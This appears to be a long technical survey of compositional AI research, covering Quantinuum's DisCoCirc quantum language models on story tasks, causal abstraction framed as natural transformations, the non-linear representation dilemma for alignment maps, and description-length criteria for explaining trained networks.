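In a DisCoCirc model, the diagram comes from grammar, so its wires and boxes correspond to words before training begins. The examples about Alice, Bob and Claire described what trained boxes might do. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Quantinuum trained actual models on short stories, tested them on longer ones, and then examined the trained parts word by word. They were looking for compositional generalisation, which means recombining learned parts to answer correctly on inputs that are larger than those in training or combined differently.

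### From a story to a circuit

DisCoCirc grew out of DisCoCat, an older design that combines the meanings of words according to a sentence's grammar. *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke, 2024) describes two drawbacks of running DisCoCat on a quantum computer. DisCoCat can't join sentences into a text, and its programs may have to run a huge number of times before a measurement gives a usable result. DisCoCirc avoids both problems by treating each sentence as a process that changes the people and things it mentions.

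Given the story "Alice walks north. Bob walks south. Alice follows Bob.", a parser analyses the grammar of each sentence and works out which words refer to the same person. The box for "walks north" acts on Alice's wire, "walks south" on Bob's, and "follows" on both. Swapping the first two sentences gives the same circuit because they have no noun in common, but swapping the last two gives a different one because both involve Bob.

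Some words modify words other than nouns. In "Alice walks quickly", the adverb becomes a frame, which is a box with a hole for the verb's box. To run the circuit, the researchers replace the frame with one box before the verb's box and another after it.

A circuit leaves out word order and many other conventions of a particular language. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, which covers circuits for English and Urdu, mentions a suggestion that this makes circuits partly independent of language.

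### Answering a question by overlap

To answer "Is Alice going in the same direction as Bob?", the model turns the question into two statements, one for yes and one for no, each of which is a circuit like the story. It attaches each statement upside down to the end of the story, discards the wires of every character except Alice and Bob, and calculates the overlap between the statement and the story. The model picks the answer whose statement has the larger overlap.

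In the quantum version, QDisCoCirc, each person's wire carries a qubit. The state of a qubit is a pair of numbers called amplitudes, and squaring them gives the probabilities of the two measurement results. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, one for each combination of results. If the amplitudes are real numbers, the overlap of two states is the square of their dot product.

The Quantinuum researchers built a perfect model of such stories by hand, which shows how this works. One measurement result stands for north and the other for south. "Turns around" exchanges them, and "follows" discards the follower's direction and copies the other person's. At the end of the story above, both people are walking south:

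| | Both north | Alice north, Bob south | Alice south, Bob north | Both south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Same direction" | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| "Not the same direction" | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

The overlap with the first statement is 0.71² = 0.5, and the overlap with the second is 0, so the answer is yes. On a quantum computer, each overlap is the probability of a particular measurement result, and running the circuit repeatedly gives an estimate of it. Fifty runs of this example would produce that result about 25 times for the true statement and never for the false one.

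Each box in a trained model is a small quantum circuit with adjustable rotation angles. Training on stories with known answers sets the angles, so nobody specifies the amplitudes by hand.

### Training on 8 actors and testing on 30

In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (2024), Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues generated two sets of stories about people walking. In the two-direction set, people walk north or south, turn around, follow someone or go in the opposite direction to them. The four-direction set adds east, west, and left and right turns. Every question is whether two people are going in the same direction, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

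They trained the two-direction model on roughly 390 stories with up to 8 actors, in which about a quarter of the sentences involved two people. In some of the test stories, that share was much higher, up to about three quarters. They trained the four-direction model on 874 stories of all kinds, again with up to 8 actors.

Duneau and colleagues simulated the circuits on an ordinary computer for training and for tests with up to 20 actors. The two-direction model scored 100% on the training stories, on new stories of the same size and on larger ones. The four-direction model stayed above 80%. The larger stories also helped the team choose the final models, so these scores do not come from fully independent tests.

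The team ran the two-direction model on stories with up to 30 actors, using H1-1, a Quantinuum quantum computer that stores each qubit in a trapped ion. H1-1 has only 20 qubits, but a compiler can reuse a qubit once a circuit has finished with it, so the team could run some much larger circuits, including one that originally needed 108 qubits. They tested 240 stories with 9 to 20 actors and 129 with 21 to 30, and ran each circuit 50 times.

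Accuracy didn't fall significantly as the number of actors grew, but there were only a few stories of each size, so the margins of error are wide. The 129 largest stories also came from two sets of 500, from which the team could use only those that fitted on the machine. The four-direction model didn't run on H1-1. In a noisy simulation with 21 to 30 actors, its accuracy dipped below chance at some sizes, which Duneau and colleagues attribute mainly to small samples.

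### What the model didn't have to learn

Duneau and colleagues built several relations between words into the models:

- Going in the opposite direction of someone means following them and then turning around.
- In the four-direction model, turning around means turning left twice.
- Turning right is the exact inverse of turning left.

They also replaced every name with "person", so all the actors start with the same weights and differ only in which wire they occupy. The two-direction model therefore had seven parts to learn: "person", "walks north", "walks south", "turns around", "follows" and the two statements.

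This is weight tying, and it makes part of the generalisation automatic. An unfamiliar name can't cause errors when a story adds a thirtieth actor, and turning right always undoes turning left. The main thing left to test was whether small errors in the learned parts would build up over a long story.

Duneau and colleagues trained five versions of the two-direction model on different splits of the data. All five were perfect on small stories, but one did worse on larger ones, which shows that success there was not guaranteed. The experiment therefore gives evidence that learned words can work in larger stories than those they were trained on. It gives much less evidence that training can discover how words relate to one another, because the designers supplied the most useful relations. The team says that future models would not generally have such rules built in, and that researchers could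 instead test whether a trained model obeys them.

### The baselines and today's language models

The team also trained a small transformer and an LSTM on the same task. The table shows approximate accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training stories | New stories of similar size | Larger or denser stories, up to 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDisCoCirc, two directions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, two directions | 66 | 58 | 50 |
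| LSTM, two directions | 68 | 54 | 50 |
| QDisCoCirc, four directions | Above 80 | Above 80 | Above 80 |
| Transformer, four directions | 66 | 62 | 50 |
| LSTM, four directions | 73 | 62 | 50 |

The ordinary networks did no better than chance on the larger stories, but they had barely learned the small ones, getting a third of their training stories wrong. They had no reliable rule to generalise, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether transformers can extend a rule they have learned.

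Duneau and colleagues acknowledge that no fair direct comparison is possible. The ordinary networks had to learn 30 separate names, which made up about 60% of their vocabulary, and had none of the built-in word relations. The training set was also tiny by transformer standards. The workshop version, *Scalable and Interpretable Quantum Natural Language Processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024), words the claim more carefully, describing the two networks as small-scale and limiting the result to this task.

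Scores on the H1-1 stories need caution because such a small subset can make a model look better than it is. The transformer scored about 61% on the 129 largest stories used on the machine, but only about 52% on the full sets they came from.

The team tested GPT-4 in April 2024, and it scored about 50% on stories of every size. Since it was at chance even on the smallest stories, its problem was not with generalising to longer texts. The team submitted the stories in batches of 50, and for one group GPT-4 answered "no" every time. Quantinuum's *Talking quantum circuits* (2024) leaves the effect of different instructions to future work and says that newer models might or might not do marginally better.

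Today's leading models should do far better than that. The task only requires keeping a list of people and their current directions, and updating it once per sentence. As with addition, a model can write out the steps or run a short program. Claude Opus 5 completed the ARC-AGI-3 games with a general-purpose toolkit, which is indirect evidence because the rules of those games are hidden, while the rules of the walking stories are in plain English. A current model with such tools should be close to perfect on these stories.

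*Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) still cites the 2024 result as a quantum advantage that contemporary large language models do not replicate. A single test of GPT-4 can't support that claim about models in 2026.

### Does the task need a quantum computer?

The argument for using quantum hardware is based on the model rather than the stories. Laakkonen and colleagues prove that answering questions with QDisCoCirc is, in general, at least as hard as any problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently. If widely held conjectures are true, ordinary computers can't do this efficiently as the texts grow. A direct simulation of 30 actors would need to store about 2⁶², or 5 × 10¹⁸, numbers.

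But a list of 30 directions is enough to solve the task, and Laakkonen and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to question answering by other methods. Even the perfect hand-built model uses Clifford circuits, which ordinary computers can simulate easily.

Their argument for a quantum model is that DisCoCirc descends from a mathematical theory of grammar, and any model with the same abstract structure as that theory must combine wires much as quantum systems combine, where each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. In a neural network, adding a wire only appends its numbers to the list. This is a reason to try quantum circuits, but it doesn't establish that they learn language better.

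The approach has a practical advantage for quantum machine learning. Large quantum circuits are often very hard to train because the training signal almost vanishes. The team trained small circuits on an ordinary computer and needed a quantum computer only to run large combinations of them. In simulations with up to 20 actors, noise at H1-1's level didn't reduce accuracy, although much higher levels did.

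### Thirty turns that act like one

A point on a sphere can represent a qubit's state, so after training, Duneau and colleagues could plot what each word did. In the two-direction model, "north" and "south" were close to opposite poles, as in the perfect model.

"Turns around" should be a rotation of exactly 180 degrees, so that doing it twice changes nothing. The learned rotation was off by about 6 degrees. Applying it 30 times should leave a person facing the original way, but it had roughly the same effect as applying it once, so the error had added up to about 180 degrees. The next table shows how an error of exactly 6 degrees would build up for someone who starts at a pole.

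| Turns in a row | Total error | Chance of measuring the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 99.7% |
| 5 | 30° | 93% |
| 10 | 60° | 75% |
| 15 | 90° | 50% |
| 30 | 180° | 0% |

The model still scored 100% because "follows" pushes both people's states back towards the nearest pole. This corrects small errors unless someone turns around about 15 times without an interaction. A story in which that happens could make the model fail, but this could not be seen from the test scores.

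"Follows" also differed from the hand-built version. It left the two qubits partly entangled, which made the original directions less certain. But the follower's state still matched the other person's, and following someone twice had almost the same effect as following them once. The two statements were close to the ideal ones in the table of amplitudes.

### Four directions in one qubit

Inspecting the four-direction model changed the interpretation of its scores, because it showed that the model had largely become another two-direction model. A perfect model needs two qubits per person to store four directions, but the team used one because of hardware limits. After training, north was placed near west and south near east, and the component for "follows" acted on each pair almost as a single direction.

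It could still tell whether people were going in the same or opposite directions. When their directions were perpendicular, it was correct if the pair was north and east or south and west, but usually wrong if the pair was north and west or south and east.

Its accuracy stayed above 80% because such cases were rare. Following someone gives two people the same direction, and going in the opposite direction of someone gives them opposite ones. The team had filled its denser stories with these interactions, which left few pairs at right angles, and had not noticed this bias when generating the data.

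Duneau and colleagues checked the explanation by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding a left or right turn created more right angles, and accuracy fell. Making one of the two people follow the other, or go in the opposite direction, raised accuracy to 100%. Both results fit the pattern on the spheres.

This finding is about a trained model, and an experiment could have refuted it. Without it, a score above 80% on stories more than twice as long as those in training would have looked like successful generalisation. The word-sized parts made the problem easier to find, because the team had to study only boxes that act on one or two people. The method depended on the model being very small, since the state of a wire with many qubits can't be drawn as a point on a sphere.

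### Four tests of compositional generalisation

The second study, Duneau's *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025), compared quantum circuits with neural networks on a harder reading task. It extended task 6 of bAbI, a 2015 collection of artificial reading exercises. In the task's stories, people move between places and pick up or put down objects. Every question asks whether a certain person is in a certain place, so the objects are a distraction. The vocabulary has eight people, eight places and four objects, and each gets a wire. "Andrew moved to the park" is a box on the wires for Andrew and the park.

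The quantum version had one qubit per noun. The final neural versions had between 2 and 36 numbers per noun, replaced each box with a small linear or non-linear network, and measured overlap with a dot product. All the versions used the same wiring, so this comparison is much fairer than the one with the 2024 baselines.

Duneau adapted four tests from earlier research on how neural networks generalise. Three of them compare accuracy on training stories with accuracy on stories that differ in a particular way:

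- Productivity uses longer stories.
- Substitutivity uses more synonyms, such as "journeyed" for "went".
- Systematicity uses familiar people and places in new combinations.

If a model's accuracy is a in training and drops by d in testing, its score is (1 − 2d) × a. A model with 95% accuracy in training and 75% in testing gets (1 − 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.57. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 because its accuracy is 50% on both sets.

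| Test | Quantum | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | About 0.52 | About 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | About 0.65 | About 0.65 |
| Systematicity | Above 0.6 | At most 0.5 |

On the first two tests, the models got about 90–97% of the training stories and 70–80% of the test stories right. The formula penalises this drop so heavily that their productivity scores are barely above the score for guessing, although the models had clearly learned something. Their generalisation on this task was not near-perfect, as it was on the walking stories.

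The quantum models did better on systematicity, where the non-linear neural network's accuracy fell to chance level on the test stories. But that network represented each noun with only two numbers, and Duneau couldn't tune every model fully. The neural networks generally needed more tuning, but they trained much faster than the simulated quantum circuits. The result isn't enough to establish a quantum advantage, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with larger networks.

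The fourth test, overgeneralisation, trains the model on some deliberately wrong answers. A model that has learned the rule should still give the true answer for those stories, while one that memorises will repeat the wrong one. The quantum model mostly followed the rule when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, and memorised noticeably more from 40%. The neural network showed no clear pattern. Even with no wrong answers in training, its accuracy on new stories dropped about as much as when half the answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising ordinary stories too.

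### "Is somebody in the park?"

Duneau then investigated why the quantum model did worse on longer stories. The study measured whether short fragments of stories had the same effect on the answer, instead of plotting each box. For example, "Andrew moves to the park" and "Andrew moves to the kitchen" should have different effects on whether Andrew is in the park, and they did.

Other comparisons went wrong. Replacing Andrew with Clara changed the overlap with "Andrew is not in the park" but changed the overlap with "Andrew is in the park" much less. The model also had trouble with the order in which Andrew visited two places, and someone else's visit to the park wrongly affected the answer. Duneau concludes that the model had learned to answer a question closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?"

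Suppose Andrew goes to the kitchen and Clara goes to the park. A model that answers the more general question of whether anyone is in the park will wrongly place Andrew there. The accuracy figures matched this explanation, because the model tended to fail when someone else was in the place asked about, most often by answering yes.

It also explains why the model has trouble with longer stories. If each sentence described someone going to one of the eight places, chosen at random, the chance that at least one sentence mentioned the park would be 23% for two sentences and 74% for ten. In short stories, the more general question usually has the same answer as the one asked, so the model could score well in training without tracking who went where.

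The design of the boxes may have contributed. Most quantum operations are reversible, so a box can't erase Andrew's previous location without an extra qubit to carry the old information away. Duneau had restricted the use of extra qubits to keep the circuits small. The "follows" box in the 2024 study did have one.

The explanation is approximate and covers one trained model, but it is specific enough to predict which stories the model will get wrong. Comparing fragments doesn't depend on picturing each state, so the method should also work for wires with many qubits and for neural versions. However, the method needs a model whose parts correspond to words, and an ordinary transformer has no separate box for "moves" that a researcher could take out and test.

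### Beyond toy stories

In both studies, the researchers supplied much of the structure that a general language system would have to find. The 2024 team treated "goes in the opposite direction of" as a single verb, and Duneau built the circuits for the bAbI stories by hand from a parser's output. Duneau accepts that English is probably not fully compositional. The meaning of an idiom, for example, doesn't follow from its words, and many questions depend on knowledge that the text doesn't contain.

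The 2024 paper named larger, real-world data as the next step. In the talk *Compositional Quantum Natural Language Processing*, Waseem (2025) showed a BBC programme synopsis as an example of such data. No larger test of a trained DisCoCirc model appears to have followed.

The more recent experiments mostly return to DisCoCat and combine language with images. *Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) found that quantum training produced better DisCoCat representations than classical training, and that these representations performed about as well as modern transformer-based models on the same task. *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026) continues this work, focusing on what the models can represent rather than how they perform on quantum hardware.

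*Mu-DisCoCat* (Abbaszadeh, 2026) reports higher accuracy than a version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on unfamiliar examples involving relations. That result comes from a classical simulation that compared quantum states using Uhlmann fidelity, a measure Laakkonen and colleagues had avoided because quantum computers can't calculate it efficiently. Abbaszadeh's tests on an IBM quantum processor used a different comparison, the SWAP test, so the advantage over CLIP may not hold on the hardware.

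## Causal abstraction expressed as natural transformations

An ordinary network lacks DisCoCirc's word-sized boxes, so a researcher has to guess which parts belong together and then check the guess. Causal abstraction is a method for doing this. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network, matches its variables to parts of the network, and makes corresponding changes to both. If the network implements the algorithm, their outputs should still match. This is more demanding than labelling a diagram, because a false label can fail the test.

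Researchers have defined causal abstraction in several slightly different ways. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) show that many of these definitions describe natural transformations.

### One intervention on a network that adds

Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, none of them negative. It has three hidden neurons, and for simplicity they apply no nonlinear function:

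h₁ = 2x + y, h₂ = y, h₃ = z

output = (h₁ + h₂)/2 + h₃

A researcher suspects that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. No single neuron holds S, but h₁ and h₂ together determine it, since (h₁ + h₂)/2 = x + y. The researcher therefore hypothesizes that these two neurons jointly represent S.

An interchange intervention tests this. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, then runs it on the base again with the values of h₁ and h₂ copied from the source run.

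| Run | x, y, z | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 4, 6, 5 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 2, 3 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

The same change to the algorithm takes S = 10 from the source and z = 3 from the base, which also gives 13. One agreement could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

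The test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same final answer. A rival algorithm might compute T = y + z first and then add x. With T = 11 from the source and x = 1 from the base, its output would be 12. The seven ways to copy one or more hidden neurons from the source give 8, 10, 11, 13 or 15, but never 12, so no group of neurons plays the role of T.

### The consistency condition as a naturality square

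Lorenz and Tull describe a model by the queries it can answer. One query is for the output on a given input. Another, written Do(S), is for the output when S is set to a chosen value, regardless of x and y. A model assigns an implementation to each query, just as a compositional model assigns one to each diagram. In the algorithm, Do(S) takes x, y, z and a value s, and returns s + z. The corresponding query on the network sets h₁ and h₂ to chosen values and returns (h₁ + h₂)/2 + z.

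An abstraction map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Here τ(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ + h₂)/2, and τ leaves the inputs and the output alone. If Q_L is the query on the network and Q_H is the query on the algorithm, the consistency condition is

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

This equation is a square with the network along the top and the algorithm along the bottom. Start at the top left with the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the settings h₁ = 14 and h₂ = 6:

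- Going across and then down, the network returns 13 and τ leaves it unchanged.
- Going down and then across, τ turns the two settings into S = 10 and the algorithm returns 10 + 3 = 13.

The square is the naturality condition. One functor sends each of the algorithm's queries to its implementation in the network, another sends it to its implementation in the algorithm, and τ is the natural transformation between the two functors. Equivariance has the same form, with a layer in place of τ and a symmetry in place of the query.

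For Do(S), the two routes must give the same result for every setting of the neurons, including settings that no input produces. For example, no input produces h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 20, because h₁ is never smaller than h₂, but both routes still give 13 for that setting.

Squares of this kind can be joined, so abstractions compose. If a network implements a detailed algorithm, and a simpler algorithm abstracts the detailed one, the simpler algorithm also abstracts the network. A researcher could therefore simplify a network in stages and check each stage separately.

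### Downward and upward abstractions

Lorenz and Tull find that the existing definitions map queries in different directions. A downward abstraction sends each high-level query to a low-level one. In the adding network, it sends Do(S) to Do(h₁, h₂) without specifying values.

An upward abstraction usually maps specific interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. For example, it maps both "set h₁ to 14 and h₂ to 6" and "set h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 20" to "set S to 10". Some interventions on the network, such as setting h₁ alone, have no counterpart in the algorithm.

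| Existing notion | What must agree | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstraction | Results for every setting of separate groups of low-level variables | Downward |
| Interchange abstraction | The same, but only for settings that real inputs produce | Downward |
| Counterfactual abstraction | Results of several interventions on the same case, with the same background conditions | Downward |
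| Exact transformation | Results of a chosen set of interventions, with no need for separate groups | Upward |
| Distributed abstraction | Results after a reversible change of variables, which can mix neurons | Upward |

Substituting specific values turns a downward abstraction into an upward one if τ maps onto every high-level value. Lorenz and Tull say that earlier researchers used only upward abstractions, but consider the downward form more fundamental. The adding network shows why, since one equation about Do(S) covers infinitely many specific interventions.

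A standard example from the causality literature has 99 people voting on a petition after a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group. It also replaces the final count with whether more than 49 people voted yes. Setting the first group's count to 20 corresponds to more than 570 million ways of choosing who votes yes, all with the same effect on the result. Lorenz and Tull verify part of this example by redrawing diagrams, moving τ past the copying dots, which they can do because τ is deterministic.

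### Matching each step of the algorithm

The conditions so far compare the results of whole queries. Lorenz and Tull also propose component-level abstraction, a stricter notion in which each step of the algorithm must match its own part of the network and satisfy its own square. In the adding network, the step S = x + y matches the neurons h₁ and h₂, and τ turns their outputs into ((2x + y) + y)/2 = x + y. The step that adds z matches h₃ and the output neuron.

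Their main theorem establishes when a constructive abstraction between causal models extends to this level. This depends only on the wiring and on how the researcher groups the low-level variables. Each high-level variable has a collection, which contains every low-level variable that can reach its group without passing through the groups of its direct causes. In the adding algorithm, the output's direct causes are S and z, so its collection contains only h₃ and the output neuron. The collection for S contains only h₁ and h₂.

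In a deterministic model, such as most neural networks, the abstraction extends exactly when no variable's collection contains a member of another variable's group. If the mechanisms may be random, the collections must not overlap. The adding network and the voting example meet both conditions.

The two tests differ when a neuron feeds two groups but belongs to neither. Each step then needs its own copy of that neuron. Copying is harmless if the neuron is deterministic, but two copies of a random neuron could give different results.

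The theorem implies that, for probabilistic diagrams, one can define a component-level abstraction by matching the mechanisms and the overall wiring, without mentioning interventions. A researcher who already has a constructive abstraction can also check the extra condition by tracing paths through the network.

Many matches in densely connected networks would probably fail this condition. Suppose an algorithm has three steps in sequence, A, B and C, and a researcher matches them to groups of neurons in successive layers. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, A's neurons can reach C's through neurons outside B's group. The match then fails the condition, even if the effects along those paths cancel out exactly. The researcher could avoid this by putting the whole middle layer in B's group, but would then learn less about where the network carries out B. Lorenz and Tull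 leave open how many useful abstractions satisfy the condition.

### A gap in an earlier definition

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had independently defined causal abstractions as natural transformations a few months earlier. They represent a causal model by all the string diagrams built from its mechanisms, then keep only those that use each mechanism at most once. They claim that this leaves exactly one diagram for each choice of inputs and outputs, and that it is the diagram for the corresponding intervention.

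Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample with two variables, where X causes Y. Suppose X is a coin toss and Y copies the result. One diagram takes a value of X and passes it to Y. Another discards the value it receives, tosses a new coin and passes that result to Y. Both diagrams use each mechanism at most once, but if someone sets X to heads, Y is always heads in the first and heads only half the time in the second.

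The fix is to allow only diagrams in which no variable appears on two unconnected wires. This excludes the second diagram, where the discarded X and the newly tossed X are on unconnected wires. The remaining diagrams no longer form a category, because joining two of them can repeat a mechanism. Lorenz and Tull therefore treat them as a list of queries.

With this repair, the definition is narrower than Englberger and Dhami intended. They had stated as a theorem that it matches a standard notion of causal abstraction, but it captures only abstractions that work at the component level for probabilistic diagrams. For example, it excludes a valid constructive abstraction that omits a variable feeding two others. The mistake did not affect the basic idea, and Lorenz and Tull recommend their paper for further reading.

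Englberger and Dhami also connect their definition to sparse autoencoders. If a network stores three concepts as directions in a two-dimensional space, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so changing one concept disturbs another. A sparse autoencoder is meant to give each concept its own variable. Englberger and Dhami describe this as the search for a natural transformation from the network to a model with separate variables. So far they have only redescribed the method, and haven't used their description to train or improve an autoencoder.

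### When almost any algorithm fits

Concepts may not correspond to individual neurons, so researchers often apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations before they intervene. They change some of the new variables, apply the inverse map and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains the alignment map so that interventions on the network have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm it is hypothesized to implement.

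Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- Some state of each layer leads to each possible output.
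- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The hidden state then still identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input, compute the algorithm's output under the intervention, and return a hidden state that makes the network give that output. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that training will find it or that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

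The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. In one task, a network is given two pairs of items and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With alignment maps limited to rotations and reflections, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. With flexible non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

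Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear alignment maps achieved perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Those models hadn't learned anything, so the algorithm must have come from the map. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

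One proposed algorithm for the comparison task, which copied the first item and did the rest in a single step, was unsuccessful. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps, since the network did seem to retain the item.

Restricting the alignment maps to linear ones makes the test informative again. On the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their scores followed the model's own progress on the task. But evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated an alignment map may be.

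### Do the categorical conditions exclude such matches?

Lorenz and Tull don't discuss this objection, although their paper appeared seven months after it. Their basic condition doesn't resolve the problem, because a naturality square requires both routes to agree but doesn't limit the complexity of the maps. Their definition of distributed abstraction allows any reversible deterministic change of variables that keeps inputs separate from other variables and doesn't create loops in the wiring. A map that rearranges each hidden layer separately meets those requirements, however complicated it is.

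Constructive abstraction is stricter than the interchange tests because the square must commute even for hidden states that no input produces. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues covers only states that arise from inputs, so it doesn't show that their matches would pass this stricter test. The component-level condition also restricts the wiring. Together these conditions might exclude some artificial matches, but the adding network shows that they don't exclude all.

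The rival algorithm, which computes T = y + z first, failed on the original neurons. Now change the variables of the hidden layer to

a = (h₁ − h₂)/2, b = h₂ + h₃, c = h₃

These equal x, y + z and z. They are 1, 5 and 3 for the base and 4, 11 and 5 for the source. Copying b from the source gives 1, 11 and 3. Converting back gives h₁ = 10, h₂ = 8 and h₃ = 3, so the network returns 9 + 3 = 12, as the rival algorithm predicts.

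This works for every input and every value of b, because the output is always a + b. The rival algorithm also passes the component-level test. Its first step matches b, and its second matches a and the output neuron. The variable c no longer affects the output, and the collections for T and the output don't overlap. Both algorithms satisfy the wiring condition because the change of variables also changed the wiring.

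The change of variables is linear, so allowing only linear maps wouldn't exclude the rival either. Sutter and colleagues allow only rotations and reflections in their linear tests, and that restriction would exclude it. Such maps can separate two quantities only if the layer stores them in perpendicular directions. The adding network stores x + y and z in perpendicular directions, but not x and y + z. The restriction comes from an assumption about how networks store information, not from the definition of a natural transformation.

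Banning all changes of variables would make the component-level condition much stronger, but it would also rule out any concept spread across neurons in overlapping ways. A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits equally well there, the match is weak evidence about what the network learned. Another option is to penalize complicated maps, and the next section describes a categorical version of this idea.

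### Quantum circuits and trained networks

The general definition also covers quantum models, where the usual account of causal interventions is hard to apply because causal diagrams copy a variable whenever it has several effects, and no process can copy an unknown quantum state. Lorenz and Tull therefore adapt two queries to quantum circuits. An opening query cuts the circuit at a chosen point and feeds in any state. An interchange query instead feeds in the state that a second input would have produced, which is easier to test because the researcher only has to choose ordinary inputs. However, an interchange query can't treat two points as one group if one affects the other.

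Their main illustration is an imagined quantum model that guesses where someone took a photograph. The hypothesis is that it identifies the weather and the type of road, uses them to infer the country, and then guesses the location. To test the part that identifies the road, a researcher would supply two photographs and use the second only for the road. If the hypothesis is right, the guess should match that of a classical model that takes the weather from the first photograph and the road from the second.

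Such an abstraction could also show that a quantum model's behaviour has a classical explanation. That would be relevant to the DisCoCirc walking stories, where a list of directions is enough to answer every question. Lorenz and Tull don't apply this idea to those models, and they warn that training a circuit to follow a classical model might remove the quantum effects that made the circuit useful.

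So far the categorical work on causal abstraction has produced definitions, a theorem about when abstractions extend to individual mechanisms, and a correction to an earlier definition. It has also precisely defined distributed abstraction, which earlier papers had left partly implicit. The wiring test is simple enough for other researchers to use.

Researchers have already applied causal abstraction to trained networks, as in the Pythia experiments, but Lorenz and Tull report no experiments applying the component-level notion to a trained network. Their examples are small models with known mechanisms, or hypothetical circuits. Their conditions also require exact equality, while matches found in trained networks are usually approximate. They list an approximate version as future work and say it is important for practical machine learning.

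## Restructuring trained networks into simpler parts

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed, but most trained networks have no obvious candidate. Gauderis and colleagues instead start from the network and propose rewriting its diagram, without changing what it computes, until its parts are simple enough to explain.

### Labels that allow someone to rebuild the part

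Gauderis and colleagues keep Tull and colleagues' condition that every box f must have the same meaning as the function ⟦f⟧ that implements it. They write this as I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧), where I_S is the explanation based on structure and I_C is the one based on behaviour. If two neurons in the house-price network have identical weights, a researcher can't label one "location" and the other "comfort", because both compute the same function.

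They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its internal steps match too. For the adding network in the last section, the explanation "add y and z, then add x" always gives the right total but doesn't match what the original neurons compute.

To rule out empty labels such as "a mathematical function", Gauderis and colleagues require compositional faithfulness, which means that someone could use the description of each box to rebuild it. If I_C* is the rebuilding step and d measures the distance between two functions, the condition for every box f is

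d(⟦f⟧, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3 − 2k), where k is the distance to the station in kilometres. The label "location" fails because it fits many different functions. The description "starts at 3 and falls by 2 per kilometre until it reaches 0" passes with no error. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε and whether d covers only realistic houses or also values that an intervention forces on the network.

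According to Gauderis and colleagues, rebuilding every part of a network necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the rebuilding is exact. Otherwise, later layers can magnify the errors. For example, if a rebuilt neuron's output is off by 0.1 and the next layer multiplies it by 50,000 euros, the predicted price is off by 5,000 euros. The definition sets no limit on this magnification.

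### The length of an explanation

Many explanations of the same network could pass these tests, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They use the minimum description length principle from statistics, under which the best description of data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, including any bits needed to correct its mistakes. For example, writing out "01" 500 times takes 1,000 bits, but describing it as a repetition takes far fewer.

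Here the data are the function that the network computes. Researchers have all the weights, so they don't have to infer this function from noisy samples. They can set a maximum error and look for the shortest explanation within it. The total cost is

L(M, I_S) = L(D) + Σ L(⟦f⟧) + L(I_C)

L(D) measures how complex the wiring is to describe, and the sum measures how complex the contents of each box are to describe. Together they make up the representation complexity, which a computer can try to reduce. L(I_C), the interpretation complexity, measures how hard it is to translate those contents into terms a person understands, so it depends on the person.

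Counting the bits needed to describe the alignment map partly addresses the problem that Sutter and colleagues found, which is that a flexible enough map makes almost any algorithm fit a network. A map that looks up the desired answer for every input would take a great many bits, but a simple map takes few. The rival algorithm for the adding network needed only three short formulas, so this penalty would hardly count against it.

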